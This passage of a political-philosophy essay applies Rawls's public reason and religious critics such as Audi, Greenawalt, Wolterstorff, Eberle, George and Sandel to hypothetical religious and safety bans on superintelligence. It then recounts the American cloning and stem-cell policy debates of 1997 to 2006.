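If the ban were ordinary legislation, Rawls's rule would let legislators vote for it on religious grounds. Many laws about technology seem ordinary. Limiting drone noise or banning a pesticide, for example, does not usually change the constitution.

Rawls's comments on nature appear to strengthen this argument. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he wrote that a correct view of our relations to animals and nature would depend on metaphysics, meaning "a theory of the natural order and our place in it". He therefore left the subject outside his theory of justice. In *Political Liberalism* he again placed the status of the natural world outside constitutional essentials and basic justice, so citizens could vote on it based on their nonpolitical values. The theological ban also concerns humanity's place in the order of things. If a devout majority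 may preserve a forest because God made it, its members could ask why they may not also ban superintelligence for religious reasons.

Unlike preserving a forest, allowing superintelligence would affect the structure of the political process if such a system could displace elected rulers. If it replaced most workers, it would change who receives income and wealth. A ban could also restrict basic liberties, particularly if it stopped scientists from publishing ideas as well as from training systems. These effects make superintelligence a fundamental matter even if the question of whether it offends God is not one.

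But those effects are only predictions. Suppose engineers proved a superintelligence safe, and it left elections, jobs and civil liberties much as they were. Rawls's rule would then give a religious majority more freedom to ban it on theological grounds, because the decision would not affect anything fundamental. Oddly, the ban would become easier to justify as the machine became less threatening.

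One reply concerns the law's official rationale. Freeman argues that when a state endorses religion, it can lower the civic standing of nonbelievers even if it does not interfere with anyone's conscience. Because equal standing is a fundamental matter, on this view a ban declaring that superintelligence offends God would raise a fundamental question, even if the machine were harmless. The reply does not apply to a neutrally worded ban that passes because people voted for it on religious grounds.

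The philosopher Jonathan Quong would close that gap by extending public reason to every exercise of political power by citizens over one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions three possible arguments in Rawls's work for a narrower scope: the special importance of society's basic institutions, the basic interests of citizens, and the need for public reason to give answers. Quong rejects all three. The first two may show that justification matters most on fundamental questions, but it could still matter elsewhere. A researcher imprisoned under a minor statute still loses her freedom. The third argument is that public reason may have no answer to some minor questions, such as how much to spend on opera, but legislators could still have a duty to use public reasons whenever they have them.

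One drawback of a wider scope for public reason is that someone who wants to preserve a forest for its own sake, and not for recreation or medical research, might no longer have an acceptable reason. Some philosophers still defend Rawls's narrower scope. Others doubt that anyone can draw his line consistently, because almost everything a government does affects somebody's rights or resources. The two sides should agree that public reason applies to superintelligence as long as people expect it to transform politics or the economy. They would disagree about a machine that had proved harmless, where the theological ban would have to rest on religious reasons alone.

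### When the science is in dispute

Public reason includes rules of evidence as well as political values. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Rawls wants citizens to rely on "plain truths now widely accepted, or available, to citizens generally". They may use uncontroversial scientific conclusions, but not elaborate economic theories that economists dispute.

Estimates of the chance that superintelligence would cause human extinction do not meet that standard. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. The estimates depend on disputed assumptions about how it would behave and how well people could correct it. A legislator who called for the safety moratorium because the risk is exactly 10 per cent would be relying on a number that well-informed people reject.

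She could make a more modest argument from uncontroversial premises, namely that specialists disagree, that extinction would be irreversible, and that a system able to outthink its operators might be hard to stop. The model law's official rationale is that superintelligence "could" escape control. Citizens can accept this without agreeing on a probability, but a bare possibility is weak support for a criminal law. People can imagine catastrophes from many technologies, and the state cannot ban them all. The legislator needs some evidence that this danger is more serious than most, and specialists disagree about how serious it is.

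If Rawls's guideline excluded all disputed science, it would also exclude much of the case against the moratorium. Confident forecasts that superintelligence will cure diseases, or that ordinary engineering will keep it safe, are controversial too. Without either side's forecasts, the result would depend on whether the law should favour freedom or caution when nobody knows enough. The priority of basic liberties might favour freedom, but it is uncertain whether building a superintelligence is a basic liberty. The interest in survival favours caution, and the guideline does not settle which should prevail.

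A strict reading would also make it hard to legislate against any new danger before scientists agreed about it, and by then it might be too late. Letting legislators use contested findings is more sensible, provided they acknowledge the dispute and others can examine the evidence. This fits Rawls's description of public justification in the 1997 essay, where citizens appeal to "ascertainable evidence and facts open to public view", but it departs from his wording about controversial science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the proper role of expert testimony as an unresolved question.

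Supporters of the theological ban may complain that this relaxation favours the other side. Conflicting evidence is one of the burdens of judgment, so disagreement about extinction has some of the same causes as disagreement about God. But a citizen who thinks the danger is tiny still agrees that mass death would be a reason for a ban, and she can say which experiments or arguments would change her mind. An atheist denies that God's displeasure exists, rather than just giving it a low weight, and he and the believer have no agreed method for finding out who is right.

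Religious citizens also may not use their faith to settle an uncertain scientific case. Rawls compares a citizen to whom the political arguments seem evenly balanced with a judge who finds the legal arguments evenly balanced and may not fall back on her own political views. Each citizen must vote for the ordering of political values that she sincerely thinks most reasonable.

The same problem affects the end of the moratorium, which lapses when scientists "show" that superintelligence is safe. A few determined dissenters could keep that question controversial for decades. If the law required complete agreement, it might become permanent in practice without anyone having justified a permanent ban. The legislature would need to specify in advance which tests count and who judges them.

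### The hope of transcending humanity

Rawls distinguishes public reason from secular reason, though many people equate the two. He treats secular moral doctrines like religious ones, because citizens can reasonably reject Kant's or Mill's account of a good life just as they can reject a creed. An argument can be logical, well informed and free of religious language and still depend on a comprehensive doctrine.

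Transhumanists, for instance, hope that technology will free human beings from their biological limits. Some people go further and would welcome a superintelligence as humanity's worthier successor. A legislator who wanted to spend public money on superintelligence for either reason would be relying on a view about what is ultimately valuable. Under Rawls's rule, she has no more right to do so than a colleague who wants to ban superintelligence on religious grounds. Like that colleague, she could state her doctrine under the proviso if she also gave sufficient political reasons, such as better medical care for all citizens.

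Equal treatment can still leave one position harder to defend than the other. A transhumanist who opposes the ban can say, without mentioning transcendence, that citizens should be free to do research unless the state has a good reason to stop them. Her religious opponent is asking the state to punish people, so he has to find a public reason for it. The burden shifts to transhumanists when they want subsidies or want to impose the risks of their project on everyone else.

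The same rule limits the arguments for the self-government ban. Rawls distinguishes political autonomy from moral autonomy, the ideal of a person who critically examines her own deepest aims. He does not count moral autonomy as a political value because many citizens, including some religious ones, reject it. Supporters of the ban can therefore argue that superintelligence would take away citizens' share of political power, but they cannot base the law on the claim that people live nobler lives when they solve their own problems, even though that claim is secular.

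Rawls's theory provides an argument against replacing humanity. He describes political society as a scheme of cooperation that continues indefinitely, and says the idea of one day ending it is foreign to this conception. He was writing about families and raising children, but the point also counts against a plan to let citizens die out in favour of machines. Someone who welcomes that plan might answer that society would continue with new members. Rawls describes citizens as persons who have a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity to form their own idea of a good life, and he sets aside theories of human nature in doing so. If a machine had both capacities, a legislator could not exclude it from citizenship merely by saying that God made humans special. But the people already living would still be citizens, and she could oppose replacing them on the ground that it would destroy their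 lives and their equal share in political power.

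## Objections from religious citizens and liberal replies, 1988–2004

Many of Rawls's critics were believers who supported liberal democracy. They defended freedom of worship and equality before the law, but denied that citizens must find a secular case for a law before voting for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the rule they rejected the "doctrine of religious restraint." The rule requires only a plausible secular case, one that competent people would take seriously even if it did not persuade them.

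Unlike Rawls's rule, this one lets a citizen rely on utilitarianism or Kant's ethics, which Rawls treats as comprehensive doctrines. It also covers every coercive law, while Rawls's covers only fundamental questions. An objection that succeeds against one rule can therefore fail against the other.

### Audi and Rorty on stricter limits

Audi asks citizens to follow two principles. Under the principle of secular rationale, a citizen should not support a law that restricts conduct unless she has, and is willing to offer, an adequate secular reason for it. The principle of secular motivation is stricter and requires that such a reason be enough to motivate her by itself. Both duties are prima facie, so weightier considerations can override them.

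Suppose a religious group wants the law to require circumcision. Its members know of statistics about cervical cancer in women whose husbands are not circumcised, but the statistics don't convince them. Audi says they should not use those figures, because doing so would hide their religious motive. He advises citizens to list their reasons and ask themselves whether each would persuade them on its own. People can misjudge their own motives, so he expects their opponents to help by asking probing questions.

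Under Audi's second principle, a senator should not support the self-government ban if she would abandon it upon losing her faith, even if the secular case for it is excellent. This is too strict if the principle is meant to protect the people the law restrains, because they have the same good reason to accept the law whatever her motive. The principle works better as a standard of honesty for citizens than as a test of whether a law is legitimate.

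He gives two reasons for treating religion differently from other controversial beliefs. The authority structure of many religions can make it natural for believers to want to dominate other people, since nothing could matter more than saving those people's souls. And people who feel certain of God's will are less likely to settle a dispute or agree to disagree. In a later book he warned of "a clash of Gods vying for social control".

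Critics reply that religious wars mostly began when rulers denied people freedom of worship, as John Locke argued in the seventeenth century. If so, a firm right to religious freedom should prevent such wars without any further restraint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that persecutors often gave secular reasons. One defender of burning heretics in Spain argued that heretics endangered the kingdom's peace, so a rule requiring secular reasons would not have stopped him. A milder argument for restraint is that laws with only religious grounds cause anger and distrust. But restraint also angers believers who think it prevents them from obeying God, and nobody knows which causes more resentment.

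The American philosopher Richard Rorty took a harder line in his 1994 essay "Religion as Conversation-Stopper". He argued that when someone invokes God's will in a political discussion, people who don't share her faith have nothing useful to say in reply. He wanted believers to keep their religion out of politics in return for the freedom to practise it.

An atheist can question the claim that superintelligence offends God, even though she cannot test it by experiment. She can ask which scripture implies it, or why God would object to a machine that thinks better than people but not to one that lifts more. *The Myth of Public Reason*, published in First Things, similarly argues that unbelievers can study and dispute Christian teaching on marriage, which draws on philosophy and history as well as the Bible. The essay adds that many well-educated people cannot follow statistical arguments,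 so debates about data may exclude more citizens than debates about scripture.

Rorty softened his position in 2003, after criticism from Wolterstorff and others. He accepted that secular people also say things that end discussion, and asked only that citizens put off such statements for as long as they can. This advice is sensible, but it applies to anyone in an argument and so gives no reason to single out religion.

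### Greenawalt on questions that shared reasons cannot settle

Kent Greenawalt, a law professor at Columbia University, doubted that citizens could always do without their deeper convictions. He set out his case in the lectures *Religious Convictions and Lawmaking* (1985) and a book in 1988. The argument has three premises:

1. Citizens must decide some political questions that shared reasons cannot settle.
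2. To decide them, each citizen has to rely on convictions that others do not share.
3. It is unfair to let people use their nonreligious convictions for this purpose but not their religious ones.

He concludes that religious citizens may sometimes rely on their faith.

Garvey (1986), in *A Comment on Religious Convictions and Lawmaking*, identifies three kinds of question that Greenawalt had in mind. The first concerns status, such as whether a foetus is a person or what people owe to animals. A theory of justice can specify how persons should treat one another without defining who counts as a person. The second concerns conflicts between values, such as whether the general welfare should override a person's right to what her talents earn. The third concerns facts too complex for anyone to settle by evidence alone. Whether a Marxist economy could work, for example, depends partly on whether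 people will make sacrifices for strangers. Greenawalt saw no obvious reason to think that someone who doubts this because of the doctrine of original sin is a worse citizen than someone who simply thinks people are selfish.

The safety moratorium raises a factual question of the same kind, which is whether the owners of a superintelligence might get careless or greedy even if engineers know how to control it. A Christian may expect them to because she believes human nature is fallen. Rawls would not let her use her faith to settle an uncertain case, but she may be unable to work out what she would think of human nature without that faith.

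Greenawalt (1986) argues in *Religiously Based Premises and Laws Restrictive of Liberty* that neither citizens nor officials should try to prohibit an act just because they believe it is religiously wrong. A law must have a secular purpose, but people may rely on their faith to help decide how much protection an animal or a foetus deserves. A citizen may therefore oppose abortion because she believes that God made the foetus a person, since protecting persons is a secular purpose, but she may not seek to outlaw homosexual relations just because she thinks they are sinful.

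### Whether public reason is complete

Defenders of Rawls deny Greenawalt's first premise. They argue that public reason is complete in Rawls's sense, so citizens do not need to add their own deeper convictions.

Schwartzman (2004), in *The Completeness of Public Reason*, uses Gerald Gaus's distinction to separate two complaints that critics often confuse. Public reason is inconclusive if citizens who use it still disagree, and indeterminate if it cannot give any citizen sufficient reason for a decision. The difference matters because Rawls never claimed that public reason would produce agreement. If two citizens weigh women's equality and respect for human life differently, each can have a sufficient reason for her vote without needing to rely on her religion. Greenawalt's argument depends on the more radical complaint, that public reason is indeterminate.

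Critics say public reason is indeterminate about abortion. They accept that respect for human life is a political value, but think the idea is too vague to guide a vote until citizens add something from their own religion or philosophy. Schwartzman replies that people should assume public justification is determinate until somebody shows otherwise. Williams says both sides assume what they need to prove, because critics often report little more than a suspicion that public reason will fail, and defenders often just assert that it will succeed.

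The defenders also disagree about which arguments public reason allows, which makes it hard to presume that the reasons it contains are complete. Quong and the political philosopher Stephen Macedo think citizens may argue that a foetus is a person with a full right to life. Freeman doubts that anyone can put that claim in acceptable terms.

Williams holds that citizens who follow Rawls may say only that a foetus is not a political person. He concludes that nothing about the foetus can then count against a woman's interest in controlling her body, so public reason favours allowing abortion with little or no restriction until birth. On this account, critics are wrong to call public reason indeterminate, but it gives a definite answer only because it excludes the consideration that opponents of abortion care about most.

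Greenawalt's argument is weaker for superintelligence than for abortion, because political values are highly relevant to a machine that might kill people or displace their elected rulers. Citizens may weigh those dangers differently, and they may need wider beliefs about human nature to judge how likely the dangers are. But they can find reasons for and against a ban without first deciding what place human beings have in creation.

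### Wolterstorff and the duty to obey God

Nicholas Wolterstorff, a Christian philosopher, objected that restraint treats religious citizens unfairly. Many believers think they have a religious duty to base their political decisions on their faith. For them, looking for a separate secular basis would mean disobeying God, a conflict that secular citizens do not face.

In Religion Online's *Rights and Wrongs, an Interview with Nicholas Wolterstorff*, Wolterstorff says that believers may use religious reasons both to decide political questions and to debate them, but he condemns heaping abuse on opponents. The legal scholar Michael Perry made a related objection about personal integrity. According to *Politics Without Brackets on Religious Convictions*, he thought that setting aside one's religious convictions would mean setting aside "essential aspects of one's very self".

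Rawls's defenders reply that public reason places some burden on everyone. A utilitarian may not base a fundamental law on the claim that pleasure is the only good, even if she has built her life around that belief. Believers may also argue from scripture and vote with religious motives if there is a sufficient public case for the law. Their religious and civic duties conflict only when their faith requires a law that has no such case.

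Audi cannot give the same reply, because his principles allow a utilitarian to support a law on utilitarian grounds but do not allow a Calvinist to support one on Calvinist grounds alone. He would exclude secular reasons too esoteric for a normal rational person to grasp, but utilitarian reasons are not that esoteric. Critics who demand equal treatment for religious and secular reasons therefore have a stronger case against him than against Rawls.

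Even Rawls's rule burdens some citizens more than others, because giving up a favourite theory when drafting a law is easier than disobeying God. But an unequal burden is not always unfair. A law that protects religious freedom heavily burdens someone whose faith commands him to punish heretics, and Wolterstorff still thinks citizens should support that freedom. He therefore has to explain why it is fair to stop one believer from punishing heresy but unfair to ask another for a public reason when she wants to stop someone else's research.

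Rawls's supporters say restraint follows from treating citizens as free and equal, but a believer may think that treating her as an equal includes letting her vote according to her faith. Klosko, in *Rawls's Public Reason and American Society*, points out that Rawls offers no evidence that most people share his understanding of freedom and equality. Klosko doubts that Rawls can justify his ideal to religious citizens by appealing only to beliefs they already hold, though he does not dispute that the ideal is attractive.

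### Eberle on searching and failing

In *Religious Conviction in Liberal Politics* (2002), the philosopher Christopher Eberle accepts much of what liberals ask of citizens. He thinks citizens should look carefully for evidence about whether a law is just, listen to people who oppose it, and be willing to change their minds. They should also look for reasons that their fellow citizens could accept. But if they look in good faith and find none, he thinks they may still support the law.

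The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a duty to try to do something does not by itself settle what people should do if they cannot do it. Liberals who say that citizens must seek a public justification for a law still need to show that citizens who fail to find one must withhold support from the law. Likewise, secular citizens should look for religious reasons that might persuade their religious neighbours, but they need not abandon a law if they find none.

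Whether Eberle's argument is convincing depends on what sort of duty citizens have to seek public justification. Eberle treats public justification like agreement in a committee, where a chair who has a duty to seek agreement may still call a vote when he cannot get it. Because the state is about to use force on somebody, his opponents treat it more like a patient's consent to surgery, where the surgeon has a duty to seek consent and may not operate if the patient refuses.

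Opponents ask what a religious citizen owes to the people he coerces. Larmore holds that respect for persons requires a justification they could accept. Eberle's supporters reply by citing Sayyid Qutb, an Egyptian Islamic thinker who wrote a learned commentary on the Koran in prison. Qutb wanted a state governed by Islamic law, and his theology gave him strong reasons to reject a broad right to religious freedom. If every coercive law needs a justification that an intelligent and serious person like Qutb could accept from his own standpoint, then laws that protect religious freedom also fail this test.

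Defenders of restraint can amend the standard so that a law needs to be acceptable only to people as they would be if they were reasonable and adequately informed. But Qutb would say that adequately informed people would know that God wrote the Koran. To show that he is wrong, liberals would have to take a side in theology, which they usually try to avoid. They therefore need a standard that excludes laws with only religious grounds but still allows the state to protect religious freedom against people like Qutb.

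Rawls's idea of a reasonable person includes a willingness to let others live by their own reasonable beliefs. By that standard, Qutb's rejection of religious freedom does not count against the right to religious freedom. Eberle can object that this builds a moral commitment into the word "reasonable". A citizen who wants to ban superintelligence on theological grounds is also harder to dismiss than Qutb, because she may support everyone's freedom to worship and object to only one technology.

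The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1987 that people should coerce others only if they can present the basis of their belief, so that the others "have what you have" and can judge it for themselves. Greenawalt (1993), in *Grounds for Political Judgment*, tests this idea on Saul, who in the Book of Acts hears the voice of Jesus on the road to Damascus. Someone who trusts Saul's honesty and memory still has less reason than Saul to believe that God spoke to him. Greenawalt compares him with a woman who sees a flying saucer land in a remote place. Others may doubt her, but she thinks anyone with normal eyesight would have seen it too, while Saul does not think this about his vision.

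Nagel's test would exclude a ban supported only by a private revelation, but not every religious argument. Some Christians defend the resurrection with historical evidence, which sceptics can examine even if they find it weak. Nagel later found much of the criticism of his argument persuasive, but his test still explains what the researcher in prison lacks. Eberle's citizen can tell her that he searched hard and listened to her objections, but he cannot give her the experience or faith that convinced him.

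### George on reasons that believers share with God

Robert George, a political theorist at Princeton and a Catholic, agreed that public policy should rest on public reasons but objected that Rawls's version excluded too many of them. George says in *God's Reasons* (1998) that most opponents of abortion think it a sin because it unjustly kills an innocent human being. They believe that God forbids it for the same reason, and that people can discover this reason without revelation. This is the approach of natural law, which derives moral rules from what reason can learn about human goods.

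George bases much of his argument on embryology. A sperm or an egg is part of a parent's body and cannot develop into an adult by itself. When the two fuse, they form a distinct organism that directs its own growth and remains the same organism through infancy and adulthood. George infers that each adult was once an embryo, and that no later change turns a mere thing into a human being with rights.

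The literary scholar Stanley Fish claimed that the two sides in the abortion dispute start from such different beliefs that they cannot converse. As a counterexample, George cites a 1997 debate between John Finnis, a Catholic legal philosopher, and Jeffrey Reiman, who defended abortion rights. Finnis used facts about embryos and challenged Reiman to justify denying them a right to life. Neither man relied on revelation, and each could answer the other's arguments.

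Liberals may reply that reasonable people still reject George's conclusion. He would say this begs the question by assuming that they have good grounds for rejecting it. Public Discourse makes a similar complaint about Rawls, who excludes Finnis's arguments against homosexual conduct although they contain no theology. But Rawls excludes them as moral doctrine, which he treats like religion even when it is secular.

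The reply works better against George's argument about abortion when aimed at the step from biology to rights. A biologist can agree that an embryo is a living human organism and still deny that every such organism has a right to life. Warnock had made much the same point about embryos that were alive and human. Audi suggests that the usual argument from the embryo's genes may need a hidden premise, such as the belief that God gives each human being a soul at conception. He allows that a purely philosophical argument might replace that premise, but thinks it unclear whether anyone has found a sound one.

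George's case is open to examination, as he says, so a rule that excluded only arguments outsiders cannot assess would admit it. Rawls also requires that other citizens be able to share the values behind a law. Cavedon (2022) gives a recent version of George's view in *The Admissibility of Christian Pro-Life Politics*. He considers nearly all of the case against abortion accessible to reason but admits that it will not persuade everyone. If that disqualifies the argument, George can fairly ask why liberal arguments that also fail to persuade everyone may still support a law.

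George also concedes that a person who believes God has revealed what policy a country must adopt has an absolute reason to support it and would be irrational to hold back. Most defenders of public reason would not concede this. George accepts restraint because he does not think God now works in this way, so his commitment to public reasons depends partly on a theological belief.

### Sandel on setting questions aside

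Sandel challenges the idea that a state can set a moral question aside without answering it. First Things' *Tyranny of Public Reason* quotes his account of how Rawls's limits would affect the abortion debate. Under those limits, Catholics could discuss the status of the foetus in church, but they could not raise it in a campaign or a state legislature, or vote for restrictions because of it. Rawls's later proviso let them raise it, but they would still need public reasons to justify the law.

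Sandel's main point, as Sikka (2016) summarises it in *On Translating Religious Reasons*, is that if the Catholic Church is right that abortion is morally equivalent to murder, a state that allows it is not being neutral, because nobody should have to tolerate murder for the sake of pluralism. Legislators can reasonably leave the question to individual conscience only if they have already decided that the Church is wrong, or at least that its claim is too weak to act on.

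One liberal reply is that the state can permit something without declaring it innocent. Rawls claims only that his theory is neutral in its aims, not in its effects, so a law may frustrate some religious beliefs without aiming to suppress them. This answers a charge of hostility to religion, but not Sandel's argument, because a legislator who thought abortion was probably murder would not accept that leaving it legal was neutral. If Williams is right that public reason permits abortion because it gives the foetus no weight, Sandel has a good example of a limit on acceptable arguments that decides the matter for one side.

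Sikka concludes only that states should be honest about these decisions. A judge can rule that a foetus is not a person, or that astrology is a poor basis for policy, without calling anyone who disagrees a fool.

Sandel's argument would prove too much if it were applied to every sin. Someone who thinks idolatry destroys souls could say that a state that permits idolatry has assumed this belief is false, but few people would conclude that Parliament must therefore rule on idolatry. Abortion differs because, if its opponents are right, there is a victim whom the state has a duty to protect. The argument is strongest when a disputed religious or moral belief, if true, would mean that there is such a victim.

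### Which objection would legitimate the theological ban

The theological ban has no secular rationale, so its supporters need an argument that lets them pass a law even after they have looked for such a rationale and failed to find it. Of the five objections, only Eberle's directly provides this argument. If he is right, a coercive law can be legitimate without a public reason, and a religious majority may forbid superintelligence because it believes God forbids it. The majority would still have to respect basic rights and give opponents a serious hearing.

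Wolterstorff's fairness objection establishes less on its own. It may show that a believer does nothing wrong by voting according to her conscience, but it does not explain why the state may punish a researcher who breaks the ban. To justify the punishment, Wolterstorff needs the further claim, which he shares with Eberle, that a law can be legitimate even if some reasonable citizens cannot see its justification. George would require an argument from human goods that did not depend on revelation, and a law based on that argument would no longer be the theological ban. Sandel could say that legislators who permit superintelligence assume that it is not a grave offence against God. But the supposed victim would be God, whom the state has no evident duty to protect, and even if legislators cannot avoid the question, it does not follow that the believer's answer is right.

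Greenawalt's own position would rule out the ban because the ban's rationale is that building superintelligence is a religious wrong. Garvey thought supporters of such a law could avoid this by changing a few words. He noted that Greenawalt seemed to forbid the argument "Gene-splicing is a sin" but to allow someone who believes that nature is sacred to oppose gene-splicing because it might upset the ecological balance. Instead of calling superintelligence a sin, supporters of the theological ban could likewise say that humanity's place in creation is sacred and that the machine would destroy it.

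The new wording helps only if unbelievers can recognise the damage. They can see that an ecosystem is collapsing without believing it is sacred. If losing humanity's place means losing political power, they can see that too, but then the law has the same rationale as the self-government ban. If it means only losing a God-given status as the greatest minds on Earth, the reworded law still has no secular purpose.

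Garvey would replace Greenawalt's limit with a rule that citizens may pursue a religious good unless it conflicts with the goods that liberal democracy favours. He ranked freedom of speech and religion above the freedom to hunt or to work for Toyota, and thought a law protecting sacred cows would probably be acceptable. On this test, the theological ban might be legitimate if it stopped only an industrial activity, but not if it stopped scientists from publishing their ideas.

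Eberle's argument would also apply to a majority that believed God wanted people to build superintelligence. If that majority had sincerely looked for public reasons and found none, it could still tax everyone else to pay for the project. But sincerity would not make either law just. Eberle's citizens must aim at laws that are in fact just, and a ban grounded only in God's command is just only if God gave that command. If God did not, the researcher imprisoned under the ban would have been punished without justification, and the majority could defend her punishment to her only by appealing to its faith.

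## The American debate on cloning and stem cells, 1997–2006

While philosophers argued over religious restraint, the American government had to decide what to do about cloning. On 23 February 1997 The Observer, a British newspaper, broke the news that scientists in Scotland had cloned a sheep. They had taken the nucleus of a cell from an adult ewe and put it into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed. The resulting lamb, Dolly, was genetically almost identical to the ewe.

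The next day President Bill Clinton asked the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, a panel of scientists, lawyers, ethicists and others, to report within ninety days. In early March he stopped federal funding for research on human cloning. According to a background paper for the commission, he cited matters of morality and spirituality. The commission delivered its report, *Cloning Human Beings* (1997), in June.

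### Why the commissioners heard theologians

The commissioners heard testimony from Catholic, Protestant, Jewish and Muslim scholars. In the chapter *Religious Perspectives* they explained that religious traditions guide many citizens' responses to new technology, and that a policy may fail if it provokes strong and lasting moral objections. They also wanted to know how far religious arguments rest on premises "accessible to others outside those traditions". Theologians often appeal to nature, reason or family values, which need not depend on scripture or revelation.

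Warnock had also taken account of religious opinion, but the search for accessible premises was more ambitious because it might produce an argument that could justify a law to unbelievers.

The Protestant theologian Paul Ramsey, who had written about cloning since the 1960s, made arguments of both kinds. He objected that cloning would require managed breeding and experiments on the unborn that did not benefit them, and an atheist can assess both objections. His objection that cloning separates having children from sexual love is harder to classify, because he thought people had no authority to separate what God had joined. He also called cloning a sin of pride and self-creation, in which human beings aspire to become a "man-God". This last objection has a theological premise and is the closest the cloning debate came to the rationale for the theological ban on superintelligence.

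The religious witnesses disagreed. Albert Moraczewski, a Catholic priest, said that nobody may clone a person even once, however good the purpose. Rabbi Moshe Tendler imagined a sterile young man, the last of a family that had died in the Holocaust, and said, "I would certainly clone him". Rabbi Elliot Dorff wanted cloning regulated rather than banned, because Jews have a duty to heal. He would let doctors clone a leukaemia patient to obtain matching bone marrow, if the parents meant to raise the new child like any other. Abdulaziz Sachedina, a scholar of Islam, thought his religion could accept some therapeutic uses as long as the child's lineage was clear.

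Religious thinkers disagreed even about the warning against playing God. Allen Verhey, a Protestant who opposed cloning, thought the warning was too indiscriminate to guide anyone. Ted Peters, another Protestant, found no theological principle that cloning necessarily violated.

The commissioners concluded that there was no single religious view of cloning. They noticed that thinkers who considered cloning wrong in itself tended to want a permanent ban, while those who could imagine a justified case tended to prefer regulation or a temporary ban. To enact "the religious objection," a legislature would have had to choose between theologies, and its law would have overruled Rabbi Tendler's religious judgment as well as an atheist's secular one.

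### A ban with an expiry date

The commissioners could not agree on most of the ethics of cloning, but they all thought it too dangerous to try. Leon Kass (1998) reported in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* that the Scottish team had transferred 277 nuclei and implanted 29 embryos to get one live lamb. The commissioners recommended that Congress ban the creation of children by cloning, but only for three to five years.

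The chapter *Legal and Policy Considerations* explains why they did not rely on other grounds. Americans presume that people are free to act, so arguments for restricting that freedom should be as convincing and understandable as possible to everyone affected. Theological analyses could not be "the sole basis for policy making" in a religiously diverse country that separates church and state. In support, they quoted Nagel's claim that nobody in a democracy has "a privileged and direct line to moral truth". They were almost as wary of secular philosophy, because philosophers have no agreed method for settling disputes between ethical theories.

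The commissioners still thought the objections to cloning, taken together, made a strong political case that it would violate many Americans' deeply held views. This resembles the argument from public feeling that Warnock used against surrogacy agencies. But American courts give special protection to decisions about having children. If cloning came under that protection, the government would need a compelling purpose to forbid it. The commissioners thought that protecting the child from danger would meet this standard, but left open whether preventing offense to people's convictions would.

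The commissioners gave practical reasons for the expiry date. Animal experiments might show that the risks were smaller than expected. A permanent ban would also be hard to repeal, because the few people with a pressing reason to want cloning would struggle to form a powerful lobby. An expiry date would make Congress reconsider the ban, although they admitted that it might somewhat reduce public confidence in the law. A draft bill in the files of Clinton's Domestic Policy Council would have had the Commission advise within four and a half years on whether to continue the ban, but Congress did not enact it.

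The commissioners had aimed for "the common ground of safety concerns", as Baptist Press put it, citing the Washington Post. Kass, a physician and philosopher at the University of Chicago, thought this search for common ground was the trouble with official bioethics. He argued that members of such panels find utilitarianism is the only moral vocabulary they all accept, so they reduce large moral questions to small procedural ones. His complaint has some merit, since the commissioners listed fears about individuality, family life and treating children as objects, but did not say in their recommendations whether cloning would be wrong if it were safe.

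### The President's Council on Bioethics

President George W. Bush let Kass try another approach in November 2001, when he created the President's Council on Bioethics, made Kass its chairman, and told its members that they need not look for consensus. The members included Robert George and Michael Sandel, two of Rawls's critics, as well as several scientists and the Lutheran theologian Gilbert Meilaender, who had testified to the earlier commission. The council's first report was *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002).

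The members unanimously recommended a permanent ban on cloning to produce children. They agreed that it was unsafe, but they also had other concerns, to which individual members gave different weight:

- A cloned child might struggle to form an identity of her own, because people would keep comparing her with the person whose genes she shared.
- Parents who had selected a child's entire genetic makeup might see her as a product and not as a gift.
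- Cloning could serve a new eugenics, in which parents copied outstanding genetic traits.
- Family relations would become confused, since a father could be his son's twin.
- A society that allowed cloning might come to look at all children differently and accept other kinds of control by one generation over the next.

The worry that cloned children would be treated as products draws on a Christian distinction between begetting and making. According to the Nicene Creed, Jesus was "begotten, not made". The Anglican theologian Oliver O'Donovan had used this contrast to argue that parents are the equals of a child they beget, whereas makers are superior to what they make. The Council kept the contrast but left out the creed. The argument still works fairly well without it. An unbeliever can understand the danger of treating children as manufactured goods, and can ask whether parents of cloned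 children would do so. She may find it harder to see a child as a gift if nobody gave it, but the word can simply mean that parents should accept a child they did not design.

The President's Council on Bioethics was divided over cloning for research. Scientists hoped to take stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body, from cloned embryos a few days old. This would destroy the embryos. Ten members recommended a four-year moratorium, seven wanted the research to go ahead under regulation, and one took no position, according to PBS NewsHour's *President's Council Rejects Complete Cloning Ban* (2002).

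The ten had different reasons. In personal statements appended to *Human Cloning and Human Dignity*, Meilaender said he wanted a permanent ban and regarded four years without cloning as a good start. The lawyer Rebecca Dresser could imagine research valuable enough to justify creating embryos, but wanted scientists to show first that they had no alternative. The columnist Charles Krauthammer did not think an embryo was a person, but he objected to manufacturing embryos in order to destroy them, because of what the practice would do to the people who accepted it. They could all vote for a moratorium because it did not require them to settle what an embryo is. They could not all have supported a permanent ban on research, which, as Sandel pointed out, most of the Council had rejected.

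The molecular biologist Elizabeth Blackburn thought the moratorium was illogical because its supporters wanted more information about the value of the research, which only the research could provide. She argued that animal experiments could not replace it, because human diseases differ from their animal versions, and that patients would go on dying during the moratorium. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga compared using an embryo that has no brain to transplanting organs from a brain-dead patient. Daniel Foster, a physician, calculated that more than 130 million embryos a year are lost naturally. He concluded that an embryo's future is far from certain, though natural deaths do not by themselves make deliberate killing acceptable.

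Sandel questioned whether his opponents really believed that taking stem cells from an embryo is like taking organs from a baby. If it is, he argued, it should be punished as murder, yet the bill then before Congress set a maximum penalty of ten years in prison and a million-dollar fine. But legislators often accept a lighter penalty than their principles imply in order to pass a law, so the penalty does not show that they were insincere.

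### Congress, the president and the embryo

The House of Representatives had already passed that bill in July 2001, by 265 votes to 162. It banned all human cloning, including cloning for research. In *Preventing a Brave New World*, testimony supporting an earlier version, Kass had argued that only a total ban could work, because once laboratories produced cloned embryos "the eugenic revolution will have begun". The House passed a similar bill in February 2003, by 241 to 155.

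After the Council reported, the White House urged the Senate to "take action this year to ban all human cloning", according to Christianity Today's *Cloning* (2002). A rival group of senators wanted to ban only implanting cloned embryos in a womb. Neither side could get the sixty votes needed to end debate. Almost every member of Congress opposed cloning babies, and safety alone gave them a reason that any citizen could accept. Congress still passed no ban, because each side refused a law that conceded the other's view of embryo research.

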